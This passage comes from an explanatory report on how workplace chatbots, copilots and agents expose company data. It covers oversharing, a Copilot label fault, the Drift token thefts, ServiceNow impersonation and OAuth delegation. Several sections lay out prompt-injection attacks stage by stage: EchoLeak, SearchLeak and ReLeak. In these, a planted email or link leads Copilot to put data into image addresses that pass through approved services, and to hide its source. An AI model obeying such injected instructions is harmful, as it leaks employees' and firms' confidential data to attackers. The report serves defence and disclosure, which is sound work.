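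Anyone who gets into the employee's account can read the contract word for word in the stored conversation. This is usually a more direct risk than the one people often worry about, that a model will learn a secret in training and repeat it to a stranger. Deleting the conversation may not erase it immediately, since providers commonly keep deleted chats for a limited period, which a court can extend. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case.

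Many chatbots also let users share a conversation through a web link. Anyone with the link can usually read the conversation, so an employee who shares a useful answer may also share the contract pasted above it. In mid-2025, ChatGPT conversations turned up in Google's search results after users shared them and ticked an option to make them discoverable. OpenAI then removed the option.

The best-known case of employees pasting company data into a chatbot is still Samsung's. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of how people see privacy when they use ChatGPT at work, cites a press report that Samsung banned employees from using tools such as ChatGPT and Google Bard in 2023 after an accidental leak. Engineers had reportedly pasted in source code to get help with it. The leak involved no attack on Samsung and no chatbot malfunction.

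Employees still have reasons to use chatbots after a ban, and some who lose an approved tool switch to another. ITPro's *Looking for workarounds* reports on a recent Microsoft 365 outage that left staff without Copilot. The security firm CultureAI found that one in eleven Copilot users switched to a different AI tool. Of those who switched, 40% used free accounts or tools that need no account, and a third of that group entered personal or sensitive business data. These figures imply that about 12 in every 1,000 Copilot users entered such data into these tools during a single outage. Another firm, Harmonic Security, measured a 120% rise in Copilot users visiting free AI tools.

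CultureAI and Harmonic both sell products that monitor how employees use AI, so they benefit from alarming figures, and they also decide what counts as sensitive. Academic researchers have mostly used surveys instead. The survey in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) includes questions on what people share with chatbots at work, how often, and whether they change names or other details first. These researchers have no product to sell, but employees may forget what they pasted or not want to admit it.

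A company that wants its own figure has to know which AI services its staff use, which is difficult when they use personal accounts. ITPro quotes the NCSC as saying of unauthorised AI tools, "You cannot manage what you do not know." The most useful first step is probably to provide an approved chatbot on business terms, with a fallback for outages, so that employees have less reason to open a personal account.

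### Workplace search and over-shared files

A copilot's search is limited to the user's permissions, but this protects less than it seems to. Microsoft says that 365 Copilot shows users only data they already have permission to view. However, John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that many employees have access to much more than the company meant to give them. Some sites are open to all staff, some files have public links, and some group memberships have gone unreviewed for years. Microsoft calls such oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

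Suppose a manager gave all staff access to a project folder in 2021, and five years later someone in human resources saves a restructuring plan there. Every employee can open the plan, but none do because they don't know it exists. Then an employee asks the copilot for help with next quarter's goals. The copilot searches for related files, finds the plan because it names the employee's team, and adds it to the model's input. The employee learns about the job cuts without having looked for them.

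The sketch in John's title has the same plot, with an invented employee called Brenda. For real cases, John relies on Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, who says he has seen agents reveal important information to employees who should not have had it in many cases. He gives no number, and Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents. His explanation is still convincing. Permission systems were built for people, and companies relied on the effort of searching to deter curious employees, but a copilot removes almost all of that effort.

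ITWeb's *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot* cites a 2026 survey by Syskit, which sells governance software for Microsoft 365. Syskit surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers in the United States and Britain. Seventy-six percent said their organisations had deployed or piloted AI tools that access Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% said they had thoroughly reviewed permissions and oversharing beforehand. The true share of thorough reviews may well be lower, because respondents were judging their own organisations.

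To reduce this exposure, Microsoft advises companies to look for over-shared content and for sites that are inactive or have no clear owner. ITWeb warns that removing access can interrupt work in departments that have good reasons to share files, so the people responsible for the information have to take part in the review. Sites with information on salaries, legal matters and planned redundancies are a sensible place to start.

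Bargury doubts that this cleanup can ever be finished. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, he compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to Whac-a-Mole, and recommends detecting exposure and reacting fast. Detection helps, but it can't undo the exposure once an employee has read a list of redundancies. For over-shared files, closing access beforehand is better protection, even if some files get missed.

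### The confidential-label fault of January 2026

Permissions determine who can open an email or document. Companies can also give these items sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", and use data loss prevention (DLP) software, which applies rules about where sensitive data may go. A rule might block an email to an outside address if it has a labelled attachment. Microsoft also offers a DLP policy that stops Copilot from processing labelled emails and documents, even when the user has permission to open them.

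Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how the policy should work. The test used an email about a fictitious "Project Bunny", sent with the Confidential label. When asked about the project, Copilot Chat mentioned an internal email but withheld its contents because of the label.

This protection failed in January 2026. Customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was summarising confidential emails despite the policy. Microsoft's service notice CW1226324, dated 3 February, attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot process labelled items in Sent Items and Drafts. Other folders appeared unaffected, although TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out that a sent email may contain the whole thread, including messages the user received. Microsoft was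 rolling out a fix by 10 February, so the fault lasted at least several weeks for some customers.

Microsoft replied that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (ITPro, *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). The affected emails were in the users' own folders, which supports this. A notice about the fault also appeared on an NHS England IT support dashboard. The NHS said that only the original authors could access the processed emails and that no patient data had been exposed, according to a BBC report relayed in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026).

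The reply deals with permissions, but customers had set up the policy to keep certain text out of the model's input, whoever was asking. Once a confidential email is in the input, parts of it can end up in a summary that the user forwards without checking where each sentence came from. An injected instruction could also cause the model to use the email's contents. Neither is known to have happened here. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact", which seems too favourable a description, because the customers' rules were still in place but Copilot Chat did not apply them to two folders.

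Office365ITPros says that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so testing that folder would have been easy. Customers can run the same test by creating a labelled email with an invented project name, putting copies in several folders and asking the copilot about the project after each major update. They can also use Restricted Content Discovery, a SharePoint feature that hides whole sites from Copilot, as a second barrier for files if a label fails. It doesn't cover email.

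### EchoLeak and its successors

The label fault showed confidential emails to people who already had access to them. EchoLeak, the flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2025, could have sent data to a stranger. The research team of the firm Aim Security found it in January of that year and reported it privately to Microsoft. Its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes an attack with four stages:

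1. An email arrives from outside the company. It reads like a business message with instructions for its human recipient and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets it through.
2. Retrieval picks it up. The employee doesn't have to open the email and only needs to ask Copilot about a related subject. To match as many questions as possible, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on topics such as staff onboarding and leave of absence.
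3. The model obeys the email. It takes the most sensitive information in its input and writes it into a web address that leads to the attacker's server.
4. The data leaves in a web request. The address belongs to an image in Copilot's answer, and the browser loads the image automatically. Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses, but a Teams service on the approved list would fetch outside addresses on request, and so passed the data on.

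The attack could reach everything in Copilot's input, including the chat history and any files or messages that retrieval had fetched. The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, so Copilot didn't list it as a source. Fortune (2025) called EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. By the definitions used here, the system was a copilot, since it could not send an email by itself. The browser sent the data out when it displayed an answer, before the employee could review it.

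Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports no evidence of malicious use, and Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral call the attack the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a system in commercial use. Because only the researchers are known to have exploited the flaw, the case is evidence of what was possible rather than of actual losses.

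Microsoft had several safeguards, including the injection filter, the removal of outside links and the list of approved addresses. The researchers got around them one by one. None of the safeguards prevented what Ravia calls an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the company determines what the model does with data from inside it. This is a form of the confused deputy problem, since Copilot uses the employee's access on behalf of the email's sender.

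Ravia also concluded that no setting available to administrators would have prevented the attack. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a newer setting that offers at least a partial defence by letting administrators stop Copilot from using external or untrusted emails as source material for its answers. In August 2026 the feature was in preview and off by default. A copilot that ignores external email can't help a finance employee with supplier invoices, so the setting may suit executives and lawyers, whose mailboxes are especially sensitive, better than the whole company.

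It would probably not have stopped SearchLeak, in which the instruction came from a link. Varonis, the security firm that found the flaw, published its report *SearchLeak* on 15 June 2026. Copilot's enterprise search accepted search text as part of a web address, and the model treated that text as instructions from the user. An attacker could write a prompt into a link and send it by email, Slack or WhatsApp. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot opened and ran the prompt with the employee's permissions.

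The rest of the attack resembles EchoLeak. The prompt told Copilot to find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text only after the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, which was on the approved list, and Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address with the stolen subject line in it.

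Varonis's published example extracted a single subject line, which can be enough when it contains a login code. The firm says the same method could reach anything the employee could, including calendars, salary files and acquisition plans. Ordinary phishing precautions would not have helped much, because the link led to a genuine Microsoft address and, according to The Next Web, filters were unlikely to flag it. Microsoft rated the flaw (CVE-2026-42824) critical and has patched it.

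In December 2026 the team that found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which describes three more attacks on Copilot that start with an email and require no click. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft documents that the sandbox for such code blocks outgoing traffic, but data still got out. The researchers know of no malicious use.

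| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the instruction arrived | In an email | In a link to a Microsoft address | In an email |
| What the employee had to do | Ask Copilot a question | Click the link | Ask Copilot a question |
| How the data left | In an image request that a Teams service passed on | In an image request that Bing passed on | Through an image address, a saved-file link or code, depending on the attack |
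| When Microsoft fixed it | May 2025 | By mid-June 2026 | Between 17 September and 15 November 2026 |

Microsoft closed each route after researchers reported it, and researchers then found others. Customers can't fix the features that leaked the data, but they can restrict access to over-shared files. Because the attacker works with the employee's permissions, this limits what such flaws can expose, including ones not yet found.

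### What agents remember, combine and send

An agent's memory can carry data from one person to another. Suppose a department shares an agent that plans its projects. A manager tells it in confidence that an employee will be on sick leave until June, and it saves a note so that it can adjust the schedule. A week later, a colleague asks why a deadline has moved. The note is now part of the agent's input, and the most helpful answer would mention the sick leave. Deleting the note would make the agent worse at planning.

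Telling an agent to be discreet is difficult because it can reveal a private fact without stating it. *Trilemma* (2026) studies how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task. One of its sample instructions forbids the agent to reveal an employee's private views, even through the reasons it gives or the subjects it conspicuously avoids. The instruction also rules out answers such as "personal" because they reveal too much. *MuPPET* (2026), a privacy benchmark for assistants in conversations with several people, uses generated notes that must convey a private fact without repeating it word for word. They include realistic details, such as the fact's effect on schedules and workloads. A DLP rule that searches for the original wording could miss such a note.

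Agents also combine data from systems that have separate access rules. A calendar showing meetings between the managing director and an employment lawyer reveals little by itself, and so does a budget with a large one-off staff cost. But an agent that reads both, along with the organisation chart, can produce a fairly accurate account of planned redundancies. That account may have no sensitivity label, because nobody classified it and the labels on the sources don't necessarily carry over.

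An agent's passwords and access tokens are often stored in files or settings on the computer where it runs. If the agent's tools can open those files, the model can read the credentials and repeat them in an answer. A leaked credential is worse than a leaked document because it gives access to more documents until it expires or someone revokes it.

Agents differ most from copilots in how data gets out. EchoLeak needed a chain of tricks because Copilot could only display an answer. An agent that can send emails, post in chat channels, open web pages or write to shared documents already has ways to send data out, and the company wants it to use them. An attacker only has to change what goes into a message or who receives it.

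Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested how well four open-source agents contain such leaks. The four were OpenClaw; IronClaw, a version built for security; Nanobot, which has a deliberately small code base; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset before every test. They monitored the operating system directly to see whether an attack had worked, rather than relying on the agent's answers. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

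The researchers ran 16 kinds of attack. In some, the attacker was a "peer", someone who already had permission to message the agent, and in others the attacker supplied a malicious skill. The table shows the attacks that matter most for data exposure.

| Did the attack succeed? | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read another user's data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alter another user's data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
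| Read another skill's private log | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
| Collect stored credentials | Yes | No | No | No |
| Send messages to arbitrary people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch an arbitrary web address | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the four prevented one user from extracting another's data, and Pirch and colleagues describe the attack as very straightforward. It worked because the agents had no real separation between users. The researchers propose giving each user a separate session store and working folder, much as operating systems have for decades given each program its own memory that other programs can't read.

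NemoClaw, which uses an ordinary sandbox, kept credentials out of the agent's reach and blocked unapproved web addresses. But the sandbox surrounds the agent as a whole, so it doesn't separate the data of the agent's different users. Its network filter also didn't stop messages to strangers. Once a filter allows a messaging service such as Telegram, the service's address is the same whether a message goes to the intended recipient or an attacker. EchoLeak and SearchLeak exploited a similar gap by sending data out through approved Microsoft services.

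The researchers used the recommended default settings wherever possible, but a careful administrator could choose stricter ones. Most tests ran on one open model, Qwen 3.5. When the researchers repeated the IronClaw tests with GPT-5.5, the attack failed to steal another user's data within the computing budget they had set. The model may have resisted the attack, or the attack may have needed more time. Either way, the software had no barrier between users. The study did not test commercial agents hosted by a provider, which may separate customers and users better.

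Before letting several people share an agent, a company can test whether it leaks one user's information to another. One employee gives the agent an invented secret, and another tries to extract it, first by asking and then by having the agent search its notes, logs and files. The test takes an afternoon and should cover both the current session and a new one, since memory may carry the secret over. If the secret appears, each user or team needs a separate copy of the agent with its own storage.

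### Controls when nobody reads the output

Permissions and labels still work for agents if the software checks them before it gives the model any data. The model can't disclose data it never receives, whether by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. But the checks have to cover every source the agent can draw on. A labelled contract may also exist as an unlabelled export in a database or as a summary in the agent's memory, and a rule for Microsoft 365 files may not apply to those copies. The January fault shows that the check can fail even inside a single product.

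Data retention terms written for chatbots only partly cover agents. A business contract can limit how long a chatbot's provider keeps the conversation, which covers most of the copies. An agent leaves data in its memory, its logs and the services it has called. Pirch and colleagues recommend detailed logs for security, but warn that logs may contain sensitive data and need their own access controls. A company that promises to delete a customer's data within 30 days has to find the data in all these places, and a contract with the model's provider covers only one of them.

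DLP relies partly on people to act on its warnings. When an employee pastes text into a chatbot, the software can show a warning and let the employee reconsider. A confidential label on a draft reminds whoever is about to send it. With an agent, nobody is there to read the warning, so DLP has to block the tool call or hold it until someone has reviewed it. Blocking works well for labelled attachments and fixed-format data, such as card numbers, but badly for paraphrased text. As the example of the sick employee shows, information can leak with little of the original wording intact.

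In the invoice case, a rule against sending labelled contracts outside the company would have blocked the attachment even though the model had followed the attacker's instructions, but it would not have blocked the same prices and delivery terms written in the body of the email. Restricting the agent to addresses in the supplier records would not have helped, because the attacker was reading the real supplier's mailbox. The reliable protection would have been to give the agent no access to the contract, which it did not need to match an invoice to a purchase order.

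## Identity: whose authority the system acts under

Every tool call runs under an account. The receiving system checks who is calling (authentication) and then whether the caller may do what it asks (authorisation), and it usually logs the account's name. The account therefore determines what the software can reach and whom the company can question afterwards. When people do the work themselves, the account normally matches the person, but an agent may use an employee's account while that employee is away, so the log may name someone who did not perform the action.

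### Five arrangements and their logs

Suppose a supplier's bank details change in the accounting system at 14:03, and three weeks later the supplier complains that it hasn't been paid. An investigator checks the log to find out who made the change.

If an employee asks a chatbot for advice and then edits a record by hand, the log correctly lists the change under the employee's name, even if the chatbot misled them. The chatbot's provider stores the conversation separately, under the employee's chatbot account.

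If a copilot drafts a change and the employee saves it, the change is still the employee's own act. What the copilot reads is harder to attribute. In EchoLeak, an outsider's email could make Copilot use the employee's access rights to gather material the employee had never asked for. If the log recorded only the account name, the employee would appear to have opened that material. Before introducing a copilot, a company should check whether the logs distinguish what the user opened from what the copilot fetched.

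Some agents act under a user's login, using a saved password, a copy of the user's token or a browser where the user is already signed in. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and notes that outside services often can't detect it. If the agent enters a new account number, the log shows the employee's name, just as it would if the employee had entered it. The log alone therefore can't show whether an employee who denies entering the number is telling the truth.

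A shared service account hides even more. If the accounts-payable agent, a nightly import script and two other agents all sign in as "finance-automation", every change they make carries that name. To find out which program made a change, the investigator has to compare the time of the change with each program's own records, if any exist. Sharing also makes an account's keys easier to steal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations never change, share among several agents or protect poorly. Detection tools look for departures from normal behaviour, so they may overlook a thief who works under a trusted agent's name.

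An agent can also have its own identity, with credentials that no other software uses. The log then shows the agent's name and, if it works through delegated access, the employee's name too. But a company can't discipline an agent, so a person has to be responsible for it. The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to set out in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk before anything goes wrong.

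| Arrangement | Name in the log | Who can answer for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Employee consults a chatbot and edits the record | The employee | The employee |
| Copilot with the user's permissions | The employee, ideally with a note of what the copilot did | The employee for what they saved; the company for what the copilot read unasked |
| Agent with a borrowed login | The employee | On paper the employee, who may know nothing about it |
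| Agent on a shared service account | The shared account | At best the team that runs the account |
| Agent with its own identity | The agent, and under delegated access also the employee | The agent's owner, and the employee who assigned the task |

### The confused deputy with company-wide credentials

In the Five Eyes agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker has compromised a minor tool but has no right to approve a payment. When the request arrives from the procurement agent, the finance system checks the agent's rights and finds them sufficient. It does not check who caused the request, so the attacker can use the agent's rights, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

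Ordinary employees can benefit from the same weakness without any attack. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent that helps developers across a company and runs on enterprise credentials, which give it access to proprietary source code and internal services. A developer who has no access to a repository can ask the agent for a file from it, and the agent will fetch the file under its own authority. This differs from a copilot finding over-shared files, which the employee already had permission to open, because the company had deliberately restricted access to the repository. Anyone who takes over the developer's account can get the file the same way.

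Goel uses the term "ambient authority" for credentials and privileges that software inherits from its surroundings. He tested a simple agent based on GPT-5.1 in four risky situations, ten times each without safeguards. In one situation, secrets were stored in environment variables, settings that programs started in the same environment can usually read, and the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs. Ten runs in an artificial setup don't show how often this would happen in real companies, but they are a reason to keep credentials out of an agent's reach rather than rely on the model to ignore them.

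He proposes replacing the enterprise agent's broad credentials with tokens limited to the permissions of the user making the request. He concedes that this requires extra infrastructure for managing tokens and can complicate work when the permissions are too narrow. An agent that depends on a user's permissions is also less autonomous than one with its own long-lived identity. Some companies choose the broad account because it is easier to run, but it gives employees more access than they should have.

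### The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025

Standing credentials are valuable to thieves even if nobody manipulates the AI system that uses them. Drift, a chat product from the sales software company Salesloft, is an example. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, used Drift to let website visitors contact it (Cloudflare, 2025). Drift was a chatbot to those visitors, but many companies that used it had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep client records.

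The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets someone give an application access to a service without sharing a password. The application receives a token instead, and Drift held these tokens for its customers. According to the company's findings, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, between March and June 2025. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.

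*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the thefts, dates the attacks on Salesforce customers from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. The attackers exported large amounts of data and then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys, so one stolen credential could lead to more. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, because the tokens they used were genuine.

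On 12 August at 22:14 UTC, an attacker used the Drift integration's credential to sign in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system and listed the kinds of data there. Over the next days, the attacker counted records, studied how Cloudflare handled support cases and looked up how many requests the system would accept. On 17 August, the attacker used a bulk export to copy the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. The attacker then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare was able to reconstruct the attack almost to the second from the remaining logs.

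The stolen text was mainly customers' contact details and correspondence. Cloudflare searched it for credentials and found 104 of its own API tokens, which give programs access to its services. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them. Salesloft and Salesforce had revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, three days after the export, and Cloudflare only learned that it was affected on 23 August.

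Larsen and colleagues advise customers to search their Salesforce logs for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user". The attacker appeared in those logs as Drift and could be identified only by details such as internet addresses and the names of the programs used. Cloudflare recommends restricting such integrations to known internet addresses, giving them only the access they need, and watching for large exports. According to The Record, the identity company Okta also saw failed attempts to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce system.

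The attackers also used Drift tokens on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only the accounts in a customer's Workspace that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the limits on delegated access held even though the attackers had the tokens. In Salesforce, however, the integration evidently had enough access to export all of a company's support cases.

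None of these accounts mentions prompt injection. A company that had tested Drift only for bad answers would have missed the risk, which lay in the tokens behind the chat window. Cloudflare accepted responsibility for its choice of tools and apologised to its customers. That seems right from the customers' point of view, since they had dealt with Cloudflare and may never have heard of Salesloft.

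### The ServiceNow impersonation flaw

The Drift attackers stole an integration's identity. A flaw in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT support and other internal services, let an outsider impersonate an employee without signing in or stealing anything from that employee. The outsider could then do whatever the employee was entitled to do. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

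Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found the flaw, which combined two conventional security mistakes. ServiceNow had given all its customers the same secret that outside programs needed to communicate with its AI agents. The platform also matched the caller to an employee's account by email address, without requiring a password or a second check such as a code from a phone. It then treated everything the caller sent as coming from that employee.

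AppOmni considers these mistakes fairly harmless on their own, since an attacker could do little more than send the support staff a message in someone else's name. The agents made them dangerous because ServiceNow supplied an example agent that could create records anywhere in the system. In Costello's demonstration, an outsider posed as an administrator and had this agent create a new account with full administrator rights.

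The agent asked for confirmation before it created the account and again before it assigned the rights. The outsider never saw these questions, because the replies went to a different address, but waited a few seconds each time and sent an approval. ServiceNow had mistaken the outsider for the administrator, so it treated the approvals as the administrator's. Human approval is therefore only as reliable as the system's check of who is approving. An investigator relying on the account name would also have suspected the wrong person.

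AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it within a week by changing the secret and removing the example agent. The US agency CISA recorded no exploitation in its January 2026 assessment. AppOmni calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. That judgement warrants some caution because the firm sells protection for ServiceNow agents. But its advice to require a second check before linking an outside caller to an employee's account is sound, and such a check would have stopped the demonstration at the start.

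### Delegation step by step

Companies can avoid both the borrowed login and the all-powerful service account. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard for this by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), distinguishes delegation from impersonation. Under delegation, the software keeps its own identity and openly represents the user, whereas under impersonation the receiving system can't tell the software from the user.

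For an employee who asks an agent to process an invoice, delegation could work like this:

1. The employee signs in to the company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, and consents to the agent reading invoices and queueing payments. The agent receives a token that represents the employee.
2. The agent goes back to the authorisation server to exchange tokens. It presents the employee's token (the "subject token") together with a token for itself (the "actor token"), and states which system it wants to use and with what rights.
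3. The server checks the request against the company's policy and issues a new token for the accounting system. As *Identity Management for Agentic AI* explains, one field of such a token identifies the user and another the agent. The new token can carry fewer rights than the original and expire quickly; Jones and colleagues give an example that lasts one minute.
4. The agent attaches the token to its call. The accounting system checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for it, decides whether this employee and this agent may carry out this action, and logs both names.

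The standard allows this procedure but doesn't require it. The actor token is optional, and the authorisation server may issue a token that identifies only the employee. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise support for RFC 8693 even if its agents impersonate users. Buyers can check by asking for a sample log entry from the receiving system and seeing whether it names both the employee and the agent.

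If the server that exchanges tokens doesn't require the program making the request to prove its own identity, a thief can trade one stolen token for others. A request for several rights at several systems covers every combination, so it can give an agent more access than intended. An agent that requests "read" and "write" for both the mailbox and the accounting system is asking to write in both, even if it only needs to read the mail. Revoking the employee's original token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens the agent has already obtained with it.

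The check in step 4 has to happen at every call. In the Five Eyes agencies' customer-support scenario, an attacker exploited a permission that the agent had checked only at start-up. The agencies want a central service to decide on each request, and the agent to prove its identity again before each privileged call. An employee who moves from finance to sales would then lose access to the accounts through the agent as soon as somebody updates the employee's rights.

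Consent is the weakest step for agents. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth 2.0 assumes a person who is present to give consent and a single handover from one application to one service. The accounts-payable agent starts when an email arrives, when nobody may be present to consent. It can use a permission that the employee granted weeks ago, but the employee can't have had this invoice in mind. Or it can act on its own behalf, in which case there is no user to name. According to *AI Identity*, companies that use OAuth unchanged tend to replay the user's token or hand out broad, permanent keys. Both practices remove the accountability that OAuth was supposed to provide.

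### Whose rights count: a worked example

A token that covers "payments" doesn't mean that the employee is entitled to pay anybody. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that OAuth limits what an application may do for a user but doesn't define the user's own rights. The receiving system has to bring these together. A cautious rule is to allow only what the employee, the agent and the task all permit. In the notation of sets:

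effective rights = employee's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's rights

Suppose an employee asks an agent to check a supplier's invoice for 18,400 euros, including whether the price matches the contract, and to queue the payment to the account on record.

| Action | Employee | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this supplier's invoice and purchase order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
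| Read this supplier's contract | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read other suppliers' invoices | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Change the supplier's bank details | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Queue a payment | Up to €50,000 | Up to €20,000 | Up to €18,400 | Up to €18,400 |

Using its own service account, the agent could have changed the bank details, as the attacker who wrote the white sentence wanted. The overlap prevents this because the employee isn't allowed to change them and the task doesn't require it. For amounts of money, the overlap is the lowest limit. Giving the agent more rights can't take it beyond the employee's rights, so the developer in Goel's example would no longer get files from a closed repository.

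The employee's and the agent's rights are normally recorded somewhere, but somebody has to work out which rights the task needs. A request such as "Deal with this week's invoices" doesn't specify them. If the model works them out after reading a supplier's email, an attacker's instructions in that email may influence the result. A person or ordinary software therefore has to set the limits before the agent reads anything from outside. For routine jobs, a company can write the limits once, for example with one list for paying invoices and another for answering suppliers' questions.

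When an email rather than an employee starts the agent, no employee's permissions limit what it can do. The company can name a person on whose behalf the agent works, but that person is then responsible for runs they didn't start. If it names no one, only the agent's own permissions and those set for the task limit its access, so the agent's account must have narrow permissions.

### When the agent hands work to a second agent

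In the example, the invoice agent needs the agreed price but isn't allowed to read the contract. Suppose it asks a second agent that manages contracts. If the contracts agent uses its own company-wide account, it becomes another confused deputy and might reveal any contract to anyone who asks. With token exchange, it can obtain a token for the employee's request that lists the contracts agent as the current actor and the invoice agent as the previous one.

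RFC 8693 allows a token to contain such a chain of actors, but according to a draft submitted to the IETF, the earlier actors are "informational only". The contracts system would therefore check the permissions of the employee and the contracts agent, which may both read the contract, and ignore the invoice agent's limits. The contracts agent would then pass the text back to the invoice agent, even though the table prohibits the invoice agent from reading it.

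If a stricter system applied the limits of every agent in the chain, the contracts agent couldn't open the contract, which would defeat the purpose of having a specialised agent. A better arrangement is for the contracts agent to read the contract and return only what the task requires, which is whether the invoiced price matches. A manipulated invoice agent could still extract some information through repeated queries, but it couldn't attach the contract to an email.

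The same draft explains that token exchange doesn't define how to preserve and verify the path when one exchange follows another. It proposes six formats, three for a declared path and three for a verified one. In each group, one format reveals the whole path, one reveals part of it and one reveals only the current actor. A single format is unlikely to suit everyone, because an investigator would want the whole verified path, while a company may not want an outside service to learn about every agent it uses.

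McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, another IETF draft, addresses a more basic problem. Existing standards have no consistent way to represent who acts for whom across different kinds of token, or to mark whether an actor is a person or an agent. *AI Identity* calls the missing chain format a blocking gap for companies and also attributes this view to NIST, but in its concept paper NIST only asks how to handle delegation.

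Until such formats exist, companies can use the Five Eyes agencies' advice as a practical substitute. The agencies advise companies to forbid agents from delegating work without approval, and to give every delegation an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. They also recommend unified logs of what agents send one another. Including a common task number in every log would also help, because an investigator could then follow one invoice through several agents without matching times.

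### NIST's concept paper and the search for standards

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out these problems in a concept paper for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The centre builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The paper appeared in February 2026 and consists largely of questions, on which NIST invited comments until 2 April:

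- Should an agent's identity be permanent, or last only for one task? What information should belong to it?
- How should companies issue, update and revoke an agent's keys?
- How can an agent have least privilege if nobody can fully predict which actions it will need?
- When an agent combines data from several sources, how sensitive is the result, and may the user see it?
- How can a company connect an agent's action to the person who authorised it, with logs that nobody can alter?

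Booth and colleagues also ask how an agent might convey the intent behind its actions. An agent's statement of intent is weak evidence, however, because the model that writes it may already be following an attacker's instructions. A log of what the agent read before it acted would often be more useful. They also raise this possibility, under the heading of tracking data flows.

The proposed project covers agents that work inside companies, for instance on staff calendars, security monitoring or software development. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. It also excludes systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions, which would rule out a read-only copilot. However, an investigator may find it just as hard to tell who opened a file through such a copilot as through an agent.

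Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* summarizes the concept paper's central idea as treating agents as identifiable entities instead of anonymous automation on shared credentials. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a talk scheduled for 10 November, reports over 600 formal responses to the paper. It still describes the NCCoE project as planned, so companies have useful questions from NIST but no tested design yet.

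### Workload identities and registries

NIST is considering several standards, including SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs. The accompanying software, SPIRE, checks what a program is and where it is running, then gives it an identity document, typically valid for a short time, that it can use to prove its identity to other systems. The company therefore doesn't have to store a permanent password where the agent, or someone who has taken control of the agent, could read it.

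A workload identity identifies the program making a request but not the employee behind it, so it has to be combined with delegation. If the same program works for two hundred employees, all its runs may have the same workload identity, and only the employee's name in the token distinguishes them.

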